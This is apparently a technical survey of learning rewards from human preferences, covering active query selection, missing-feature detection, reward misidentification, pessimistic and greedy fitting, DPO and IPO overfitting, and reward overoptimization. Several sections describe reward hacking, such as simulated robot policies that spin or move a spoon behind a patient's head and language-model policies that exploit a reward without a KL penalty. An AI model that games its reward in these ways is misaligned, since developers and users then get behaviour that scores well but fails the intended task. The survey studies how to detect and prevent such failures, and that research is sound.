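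The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over all weights θ, rather than a single best estimate, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. If the prior is uniform, the logarithm of this distribution is a constant minus the preference loss. Because the loss is convex, the distribution is log-concave, so it cannot have several separate peaks. A neural-network reward does not guarantee this. The guarantee is useful because the algorithm represents the distribution by random samples, and a sampler can easily miss a distant peak.

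Each answer lowers the probability of weights that predicted the opposite choice. Sadigh and colleagues call this removing volume, and they choose the pair of trajectories A and B that maximizes

min{E[1 − P(A preferred | θ)], E[1 − P(B preferred | θ)]}.

The minimum ensures that the query removes a substantial volume whichever answer the person gives. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the guarantee that, with ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, the method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For ε = 0.05, three times as many queries guarantee at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes. The proof ignores errors in the search for the best pair, which is a non-convex problem.

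In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method converged faster than methods that did not actively choose their queries or did not design new trajectories for them. In a later study, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving. The reward had four features, and about 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving.

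However, a well-behaved fitting problem does not guarantee informative data. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that the volume criterion can rate comparing a trajectory with itself as the best possible query, even though the answer reveals nothing about θ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each answer to this query has a 50% chance for every θ, so both expectations equal 1/2, the highest value the minimum can take. Choosing queries by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ, avoids this problem because such a query scores zero. It also led to faster learning in simulations. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the volume criterion produced several pairs that real users could not tell apart.

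The simulations also cannot reveal misspecification, the main risk of a linear reward, where no weighting of the chosen features matches the person's true reward. Bıyık and Sadigh drew a random weight vector as the simulated person's true reward, using the same features as the learner, and measured the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. This test measures only estimation error, because the learner's features can always express the true reward.

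Even with the right features, a linear reward may have the wrong shape. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows that, in a ball-tossing task, the trajectories with the highest linear reward always lie near the corners of the region of achievable feature values. Similarly, a linear reward on speed can favour the fastest or the slowest motion but never a moderate one. An engineer who foresees the problem can add a feature for the squared distance from a target speed. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which can represent curved preferences. With fixed settings, the Gaussian process is equivalent to a linear model with a very large, possibly infinite, set of fixed features, so the distribution over rewards is still log-concave.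 But it cannot respond to anything the original features do not measure.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

A person may correct a robot for a reason that none of its features captures. An ordinary learning algorithm will still adjust the weights θ on the features φ it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a confidence parameter b to the model, so that the probability of a demonstrated motion is proportional to exp(b θ·φ). They estimate θ and b from the data, fixing the length of θ at 1 because otherwise doubling θ and halving b would leave the probabilities unchanged. The estimate of b is high for a θ that explains the motion well, and low for every θ if none does. At b = 0 the motion is equally probable under every θ, so the demonstration does not change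 the beliefs about θ.

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The reward had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Confidence was low for every set of weights when people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that no feature measured.

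The method failed when the starting position changed. Some motions that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered this confidence because other participants had passed close to the laptop.

For physical corrections, the calculation has to run while the robot moves. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup is inefficient, so the person probably wasn't trying to change the cup's distance from the table. The algorithm uses the extra effort to estimate the probability that the features explain the correction, and makes a smaller update when that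 probability is low.

In a user study, another twelve people corrected a cup that was too high or tilted. In the half of the tasks where the reward lacked the feature they were correcting, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired features than a standard method that trusted every correction (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348). This makes sense because the method prevents wrong updates but cannot learn a preference about tilt without a feature for tilt.

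### Flexible rewards that rely on the wrong features

A neural network can combine many raw measurements, so an engineer does not have to anticipate every concern. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what such a network learns. They used simulated tasks with known true rewards: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. They generated trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, and labelled pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. They then trained a network with two hidden layers on up to 52,326 of these comparisons, and trained a policy on the reward it learned.

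| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned reward: policy trained on it / on true reward | Success rate: policy trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the worse policy in every task, so the problem was the reward and not poor policy optimization, even though the reward ranked more than 92% of test pairs correctly. Reward hacking therefore occurred even with noiseless labels and all the relevant measurements available. However, all 52,326 pairs came from only 324 trajectories, so the coverage was narrower than the number of pairs suggests.

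In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on distance to the target and the force used, but high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. The network therefore gave speed a small positive effect on predicted reward, and the policy then reached speeds far outside the training data. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs Tien and colleagues removed.

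That remedy did not help with feeding, because there the network misused a relevant input. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicted reward about as well as the distance did. The network learned to give higher reward as the signed difference changed in one direction, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

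Larger networks did not reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. On small datasets, larger networks did worse. Tien and colleagues also compared two networks using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions on a chosen set of states. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

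Two other remedies failed. Penalizing the policy when a second network estimated that it had left the training distribution gave the policy another function to exploit. Performance remained poor after 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, although Tien and colleagues describe this test as preliminary. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but adding a hand-made input that recorded whether the robot had completed a scratch drastically improved performance.

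### Comparing the two failures

A missing feature can be as harmful as a spurious one. In one setup of the feeding task, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs when the reward model could observe the food. Without that information, success fell to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. Without it, the reward model also gave more weight to irrelevant joint angles and actions.

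Making the reward linear does not by itself prevent either failure. In the reaching task, a linear reward on distance and squared force would match the true reward and have no speed term to exploit. A linear reward on the 13 raw inputs could still reward speed, and it could not represent distance. In the feeding task, a linear reward on the signed difference would have to keep increasing with distance from the mouth, either in front of it or behind it, whereas a network can represent a peak at the mouth. The benefit in these cases comes from choosing the right features. Tien and colleagues compared only networks, so their results do not show how a linear reward would have performed.

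A small set of features makes some errors easier to detect, but only if an engineer checks how well the model explains people's choices. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive model is more likely to find some explanation for any single correction, so it takes much more human input to show that every explanation is wrong. The high test accuracies in the three simulated tasks did not reveal the errors either.

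These early experiments were small. The network for the reaching task had about 10,000 weights, and the preferences came from a formula rather than people. The 2025 experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar on language-model rewards suggest that the problem also arises outside robotics. Robotics researchers have moved on to behaviour that is harder to describe with a short list of features. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) learn from people's rankings of robot trajectories, gestures and voices by searching a space of behavioural representations. Such a representation can still omit something people care about, and the omission may be harder to notice than one in a list of named features.

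## A linear reward on fixed language-model features

Nobody can list by hand all the features that make a text good. Zhu and colleagues instead use the numbers that a pretrained language model's last layer computes for a prompt x and response y as the features φ(x, y). They fit the linear reward θ·φ(x, y) to comparisons by maximum likelihood and prove that the fitted weights converge, in a particular sense, to the true ones. They also prove that this approach can still lead to a bad policy, even though the linear model is correct and the loss is convex.

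### The assumptions and the error bound

The analysis makes three assumptions:

- The true reward is exactly θ*·φ(x, y) for some weights θ*, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- The feature map φ is known and fixed, and no feature vector is longer than L.
- The weight vector θ* has length at most B, and its entries sum to zero. The fit searches only among weights that meet the same conditions.

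The assumption of fixed features suits experiments that train only the reward head (the final linear layer). But in practice, as Liu and colleagues note, developers usually train all the reward model's parameters together, so the features change during fitting.

Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Write Σ for the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the comparisons, where z_i is again a difference between two feature vectors, and write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv). For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

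‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here C is a universal constant, and γ is the lower bound on the curvature coefficients in the Hessian. If γ is fixed and λ is small, the error is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

Because the loss curves upward, its value at θ̂ lies above its tangent at θ* by at least a constant multiple of γ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ. But θ̂ minimizes the loss, so the loss there is no higher than at θ*. The tangent must therefore fall by at least that multiple between θ* and θ̂. Its slope is an average of n random terms with mean zero, one for each person's choice, and has size of order √(d/n). Since the slope is small and the curvature is bounded below, the error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ must also be small.

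Strong preferences make the guarantee much weaker, because they allow γ to be tiny and the error bound is proportional to 1/γ.

Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to rankings of several responses. OpenAI split such rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT, an early assistant. Estimates from this method and from maximum likelihood on whole rankings both converge at the 1/√n rate, but those from whole rankings are more precise in large samples.

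### What the covariance norm measures

The norm has a simple meaning when λ = 0:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σ ((θ̂ − θ*)·z_i)².

This is the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. A small value therefore guarantees accurate gaps on those pairs but not on others.

Suppose a fraction p of the comparisons differ by one unit along some direction and the rest do not differ along it. An error of size s in that direction adds only s√p to the norm. If the norm is at most 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02 when p is 1/4, and as large as 1 when p is 1/10,000.

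If only one comparison in the dataset varies along the direction, p equals 1/n. The bound on the norm shrinks like 1/√n, but the permitted error is that bound divided by √p, so the two effects cancel and collecting more comparisons of other kinds never reduces the permitted error. If no comparison varies along the direction, the λ term permits an error of order B, which is no better than the original assumption about the length of θ*.

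### A greedy policy that stays bad

Zhu and colleagues use this weakness to build a counterexample with one prompt, four responses and three features. The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the length limit B is 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
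| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons determine the second weight accurately when n is large. The fitted rewards in the table are calculated assuming this accuracy. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight.

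C is better than B by 1, but B wins that comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight increases, so only the length limit stops that weight from growing, at about 1.36. The greedy policy chooses the response with the highest fitted reward. A's fitted reward exceeds D's by exactly the first weight, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount, so whenever the first weight is positive, the policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D.

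The theorem states an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof uses only samples in which the results for A and B are close to their expected frequencies. Such samples have a probability of at least one half once n exceeds 500, which gives a loss of at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. A direct calculation also covers smaller n. After a win for B, the first weight can fail to be positive only if A beats B so often that a large second weight uses up the length limit. This has a probability of at most about 2% for any n, so the expected loss is always at least 0.26.

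In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the weight error in the covariance norm shrank while the greedy policy did not improve. The policy failed to improve because it exploited estimation error in a direction that the comparisons covered poorly. This happened even though the optimizer had found the global minimum and the model class contained the true reward.

The data design is extreme, because the crucial pair receives only one comparison no matter how large n becomes. If it received even 1% of the comparisons, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for greedy policies when coverage is uneven, but does not show that they usually fail.

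### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimism addresses the problem without new data. Zhu and colleagues define a confidence set, which contains every permitted θ with

‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f,

where f is the right-hand side of the error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in this set. The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it:

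Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(π) − v)‖.

Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector. The score is the fitted reward minus a penalty, which is large when the policy's features point in directions that the comparisons barely cover. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest score.

In the example, take v to be zero, which is also the feature vector of C. With 10,000 comparisons, the penalty is about 100f for A and B, f for D, and zero for C. C's score is therefore exactly 0. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the scores of A and B cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the pessimistic policy chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1. It switches permanently to D once the second weight is clearly positive in the data, which takes about 1,600 comparisons by the usual standard of two standard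 errors.

The guarantee for the pessimistic policy π̂ is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

loss of π̂ ≤ f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(π*) − v)‖,

where π* is the optimal policy. The loss shrinks like 1/√n as long as the data cover π* well. Coverage of other policies doesn't matter, because the score never overestimates them when the true weights lie in the confidence set. If π̂ scores at least as well as π*, its true value must be at least as high as the score of π*. Only the uncertainty about π* itself can therefore cause a loss. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

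The reference vector is necessary because comparisons cannot determine the weight on a shared feature, as in the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). With v = 0, the penalty for (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks. Setting v to (1, 0) removes the shared part and keeps the norm in the penalty at or below 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. For the same reason, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), which keeps the linear assumption, measures reward relative to a reference policy.

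Another remedy is to collect the missing comparisons. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give a simpler example of the same failure, with N prompts and two responses to each. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). A developer who samples far fewer than N prompts at random will probably miss this one, and the fitted reward will rank its two responses wrongly. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt; the average loss would be small, since only one prompt in N is affected. Their algorithm selects the comparison whose reward gap is most uncertain, and its worst-case loss falls like 1/√n. In tests with the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, it produced better policies than random sampling did from the same number of comparisons.

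### Where the proof needs a linear reward

Each stage of the argument uses the assumption differently. The curvature bound requires a reward that is linear in its weights, because otherwise the loss may not be convex. The slope at θ* averages to zero only if σ(θ*·z_i) is the true probability of each choice, which requires the true reward to lie in the model class. The penalty covers even responses that nobody has compared, because their rewards depend on the same weights. A small error in the weights then guarantees a small error in the reward of any response whose features lie in well-covered directions.

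This last step can fail badly when the true reward isn't linear. Suppose the only feature is the number of paragraphs, and responses of one, two and ten paragraphs have true rewards of 0, 1 and −5. The data contain 10,000 comparisons between one-paragraph and two-paragraph responses. The fitted weight is about 1 per paragraph, with a standard error of about 0.02. The ten-paragraph response then has a fitted reward about 9 higher than the one-paragraph response, and subtracting two standard errors still leaves about 8.6, so the pessimistic policy chooses it. More comparisons of the same kind would shrink the penalty without changing the error in the fitted reward. Coverage is excellent as measured by the covariance norm, because the data cover the only feature direction.

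Without the linearity assumption, the fit still converges to the linear reward that best predicts choices on the compared pairs. But the loss of the resulting policy need not vanish. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the loss that remains in RLHF by the largest error in any reward gap,

max over y, y' of [(r*(y) − r*(y')) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y'))],

where r* is the true reward and r̂ the fitted one. The maximum includes pairs that nobody compared. In the paragraph example the bound is 14, and the actual loss is 6. If the features describe good responses so well that this error is small everywhere, the linear guarantee remains approximately useful. The comparisons alone cannot show whether that is the case.

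### The bound for nonlinear rewards

An appendix by Zhu and colleagues covers rewards that are not linear in their weights. It assumes that rewards have size at most α₀, that their gradients with respect to the weights have length at most α₁, and that their second derivatives have size at most α₂. The true reward must still lie in the class. The error bound becomes

C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²),

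with the gradients of the reward at the true weights taking the place of the features in Σ.

A linear reward has α₂ = 0, which recovers the earlier bound. Otherwise, two terms in the bound remain however large n becomes. With α₀ = 1 and α₂ = 0.1, the term α₂B²/γ is about 0.95B², so the guaranteed error is of the same order as B, which adds almost nothing to the assumption that the weights have length at most B. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove these terms.

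Such a confidence set is also hard to use with a network, because d is now the number of weights and Σ has d² entries. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the KL penalty that RLHF already uses. This penalty measures distance in probability, not in features. A response can be common under the reference policy yet differ from others in a way that none of the comparisons test, or be rare even though its features lie in well-covered directions.

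### Pessimistic reward models after 2023

Later work applies pessimism to larger reward models. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives a low score to the policy that exploits it. Their objective is

min over r of { max over π of [V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref)] + c L(r) },

where V_r(π) is the policy's average reward under r, L is the preference loss and c is a positive weight. To simplify the inner maximum, they consider only policies that sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tune an ordinary reward model on this objective by gradient descent.

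They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with about one billion parameters. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used a larger language model to judge the policies' summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) |
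|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to severe reward hacking, while training on the pessimistic reward produced a good policy very far from the reference. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking. But the best result with pessimism is only slightly better than ordinary RLHF with the KL penalty, so the main gain is that the penalty becomes unnecessary. The accompanying theorem has the same 1/√n rate and still assumes that the true reward lies in the model class. It also applies to an exact solution of the objective, which gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to find.

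Other methods derive the penalty from a measure of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and show that the KL-regularized objective then has an effective reward of

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m − s²/(2β). With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25. The penalty is therefore quadratic in the uncertainty, whereas the penalty of Zhu and colleagues is linear.

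The theory behind these methods also still uses the linear model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty very similar to the 2023 one, but computes the covariance from the features of the supervised fine-tuned model's responses rather than from differences between compared responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies policies that pick the best of several samples. It assumes that the true reward is linear in the last-layer features and that the learned reward is wrong only in directions outside the familiar data. This second assumption rules out errors like the one in the paragraph example.

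### Why greedy fitting can work with a KL penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a result that seems to contradict the counterexample. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the policy that is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. "Greedy" here means that they don't correct the fitted reward for uncertainty. The policy still samples responses, with probabilities given by the formula for π_r.

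The proof depends on how far this policy can move. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every response

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

Every candidate policy therefore produces a given response at most e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy, so a fitted reward that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is also reasonably accurate on any candidate's. Without the penalty, no such limit exists, because the greedy policy can put all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

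The penalty also makes small reward errors less costly. Near the optimum, the penalized objective is flat, so the loss is at most 1/β times an average of the squared reward error. Since the squared error shrinks like 1/n, so does the loss. To reach a loss of at most ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ (6/β) e^(2/β + 1) K log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of reward functions in the class and K measures how well the comparisons cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The class must contain the true reward, but that reward need not be linear.

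Suppose the reference policy chooses each of the four responses in the example a quarter of the time. D never appears in the data, so K is infinite and the example does not meet the coverage condition. The KL penalty alone does not prevent the failure. If B wins its single comparison with C and n is large, the loss in the penalized objective is about 0.07 for β = 10, 0.60 for β = 1 and 1.00 for β = 0.1. More comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. A strong penalty keeps the loss small only because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

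The two results therefore assume different data coverage. In the 2023 counterexample, the data cover the best response but not the bad ones that the fit overrates, and pessimism protects the policy. In the 2025 theorem, the data cover everything the reference policy tends to produce, so the fit cannot greatly overrate a response that matters. Developers can come close to this condition by asking people to compare samples from the reference policy.

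The drawback of greedy fitting is the exponential factor in its bound. The part of the bound that depends only on β is about 120 for β = 1 but about 79 billion for β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether this factor is necessary. In their simulations, which collected new comparisons during training, greedy fitting did almost as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain responses. But the simulations used β = 1, so they do not test the weak penalties for which the bound is very large.

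Two papers support keeping pessimism when coverage is uneven. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes pessimism as provably beneficial even with a KL penalty. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) constructs a single-decision problem in which the greedy method fails despite the penalty, even though the data cover the optimal policy well. The learner in that problem observes rewards directly, so the failure does not depend on having only comparisons.

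## Overfitting when preferences are learned offline

In offline preference learning, developers collect all the comparisons before training, and nobody judges the responses the policy later produces. DPO normally works this way. Its loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so a large β should keep the policy close to the reference whatever the judgements are, but in one very common situation it does not.

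### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where people always prefer response y to response y'. As in the earlier example of ten wins in ten, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y over y' by e^(gap/β), which is infinite for every penalty strength β, so the policy never produces y'. The closer win rates are to 0% or 100%, the less the penalty restrains the policy. Infinite gaps are common in practice because many pairs are judged only once.

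RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model and so underfit it. The reward gap between preferred and rejected responses then stays finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses this protection.

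The failure occurs even if every response has its own score s(y), with π(y) proportional to e^(s(y)). Like the table of rewards, this table of scores is fully expressive and gives a convex loss, but no finite scores minimize the loss on these data. The failure therefore does not require a poor local minimum or a class that is too small.

Using a smaller class of reward models may not prevent overfitting. Suppose the reward has a single weight, on the number of sources a response cites. If the response with more sources wins every comparison, that weight also grows without limit.

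### A finite target: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that DPO maximizes. They write a general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y'))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from the distribution that supplied the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit, and it rewards small gains near certainty very heavily. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 91%.

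Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. For a comparison that y won, the loss is

[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

The loss is zero when the difference between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β), which is finite for every positive β. Increasing the difference beyond this value raises the loss, whereas the DPO loss would continue to fall.

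If y wins a share p of its comparisons with y', the best difference is (2p − 1)/(2β) under IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO. The table gives the resulting probability of y when the reference policy chooses each response half the time.

| β | DPO, 7 wins in 10 | DPO, 10 wins in 10 | IPO, 7 wins in 10 | IPO, 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1% | 100% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 100% | 55.0% | 62.2% |
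| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 100% | 88.1% | 99.3% |

For a table of scores, the IPO loss is quadratic, so it is also convex. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best policy if the data cover every response the reference policy can produce. IPO therefore avoids the infinite gap by changing the loss, without reducing expressivity.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tested the DPO and IPO losses on three responses, A, B and C, with one judgement per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put almost all the probability on A at every β tested. With a large β, IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy.

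Their next experiment included a response, C, that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the decrease depended on β. They consider this case much more common in real data, where most responses appear only once or twice. The dataset they print for this experiment cannot produce the result, because it contains only comparisons between A and B, so neither loss would depend on C's score. But the claim about DPO follows from its loss, since lowering the score of a response that has only lost reduces the loss on every comparison in which it appears.

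*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses, but not how far either one moves from the reference policy. Suppose A always beats B, nobody has compared C with anything, the reference is uniform and β = 1. IPO then requires only that A be about 1.65 times as likely as B. A policy that produces A 62% of the time and B 38% meets this condition, and so does one that produces C 99% of the time and splits the rest between A and B in the same ratio.

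The fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target for the policy's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses is the reference policy's log-ratio plus 1/(2β). If the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, IPO reverses their order only when β is below about 0.11. With β = 0.5, the rejected response remains 37 times as likely. Keeping the rejected response more likely helps if the judgement was an accident but hurts if it was right.

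### Rare comparisons and iterative data smoothing

Separate reward models can overfit in the same way, so developers often train them for only one pass through the data (one epoch). *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the overfitting to responses that people rarely compare.

In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B, enough to estimate the gap between them accurately, but only one of A with C. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, an unrestricted fit gives C an infinitely higher reward than A, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses C, losing 1 in true reward.

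They turn the example into a theorem by giving each of the n comparisons a 1/n chance of involving A and C. For any n above 500, the fitted reward's expected loss on new comparisons is then arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. This probability is roughly the 37% chance that the pair occurs exactly once times the 27% chance that C wins.

Stopping early helps because the first gradient step from equal scores moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, A has about 460 more wins than losses, while C has at most one more. A therefore ranks first even if it lost to C. But a single step leaves the scores far from their true values, and it favours responses that people compared often over equally good ones that they compared rarely.

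Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels along with the reward. Each comparison starts with a label q_i = 1, meaning that the recorded winner is certain to be better. Each round then has two steps:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on the reward model, using the loss −q_i log σ(gap_i) − (1 − q_i) log σ(−gap_i), averaged over the comparisons.
2. Move each label toward the model's own prediction: replace q_i with (1 − η)q_i + η σ(gap_i), where η is between 0 and 1.

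The more often a pair appears in the data, the faster its gap changes, while every label moves at a rate set by η. The frequent pair's gap reaches the value that fits the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. The rare pair's gap starts at zero and hardly moves, so its label drifts toward 1/2 and stops pushing C upward.

Zhu and colleagues analyse this with simplified equations that use one label for all the comparisons of a pair. In those equations the gap eventually returns to zero, so their guarantee covers only a limited period of training. In the algorithm itself, every comparison has its own label, and for a linear reward the end point is easy to calculate. One round changes the weights by

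(α/n) Σ (q_i − σ(θ·z_i)) z_i,

and, if the steps are small, it changes each label by −η(q_i − σ(θ·z_i)). Each change in the weights is therefore −α/(ηn) times the sum of the label changes multiplied by z_i. Training ends when every label matches its prediction, by which time label i has fallen by σ(−θ·z_i). If the weights started at zero, they end where

Σ σ(−θ·z_i) z_i = (ηn/α) θ.

This is the condition for the optimum under a ridge penalty of strength λ = ηn/α. So for linear rewards, including tables of scores, smoothing the labels is a form of ridge regularization, and whether it works depends on λ. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, if C wins its only comparison, λ = 2 keeps A first but λ = 1 does not.

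Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a version of their example with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses, using a single random seed. The ordinary fit overfitted, and so did the pessimistic method from their 2023 paper, probably because it subtracts a finite penalty from rewards that can grow without limit. With smoothing, the error on new comparisons fell until training converged, and the policy reached the best response.

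Zhu and colleagues also tested reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 6-billion-parameter reward model relabelled the data and served as the true reward. The ordinary models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the error of the smoothed models continued to fall. For each method, they then trained a policy on the reward model with the lowest validation error. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. Stopping the ordinary reward model's training at the lowest validation error therefore did not prevent overoptimization.

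Bad labels could damage the smoothed models too, so Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint after each epoch. The simulated judgements followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiments do not show how well smoothing works when no score can represent the preferences.

### Overoptimization within a single epoch

Repeated training on the same comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, because policies can deteriorate before they have seen all the data once. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the difference between the implicit rewards,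 so a comparison contributes no gradient once its gap exceeds 1. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

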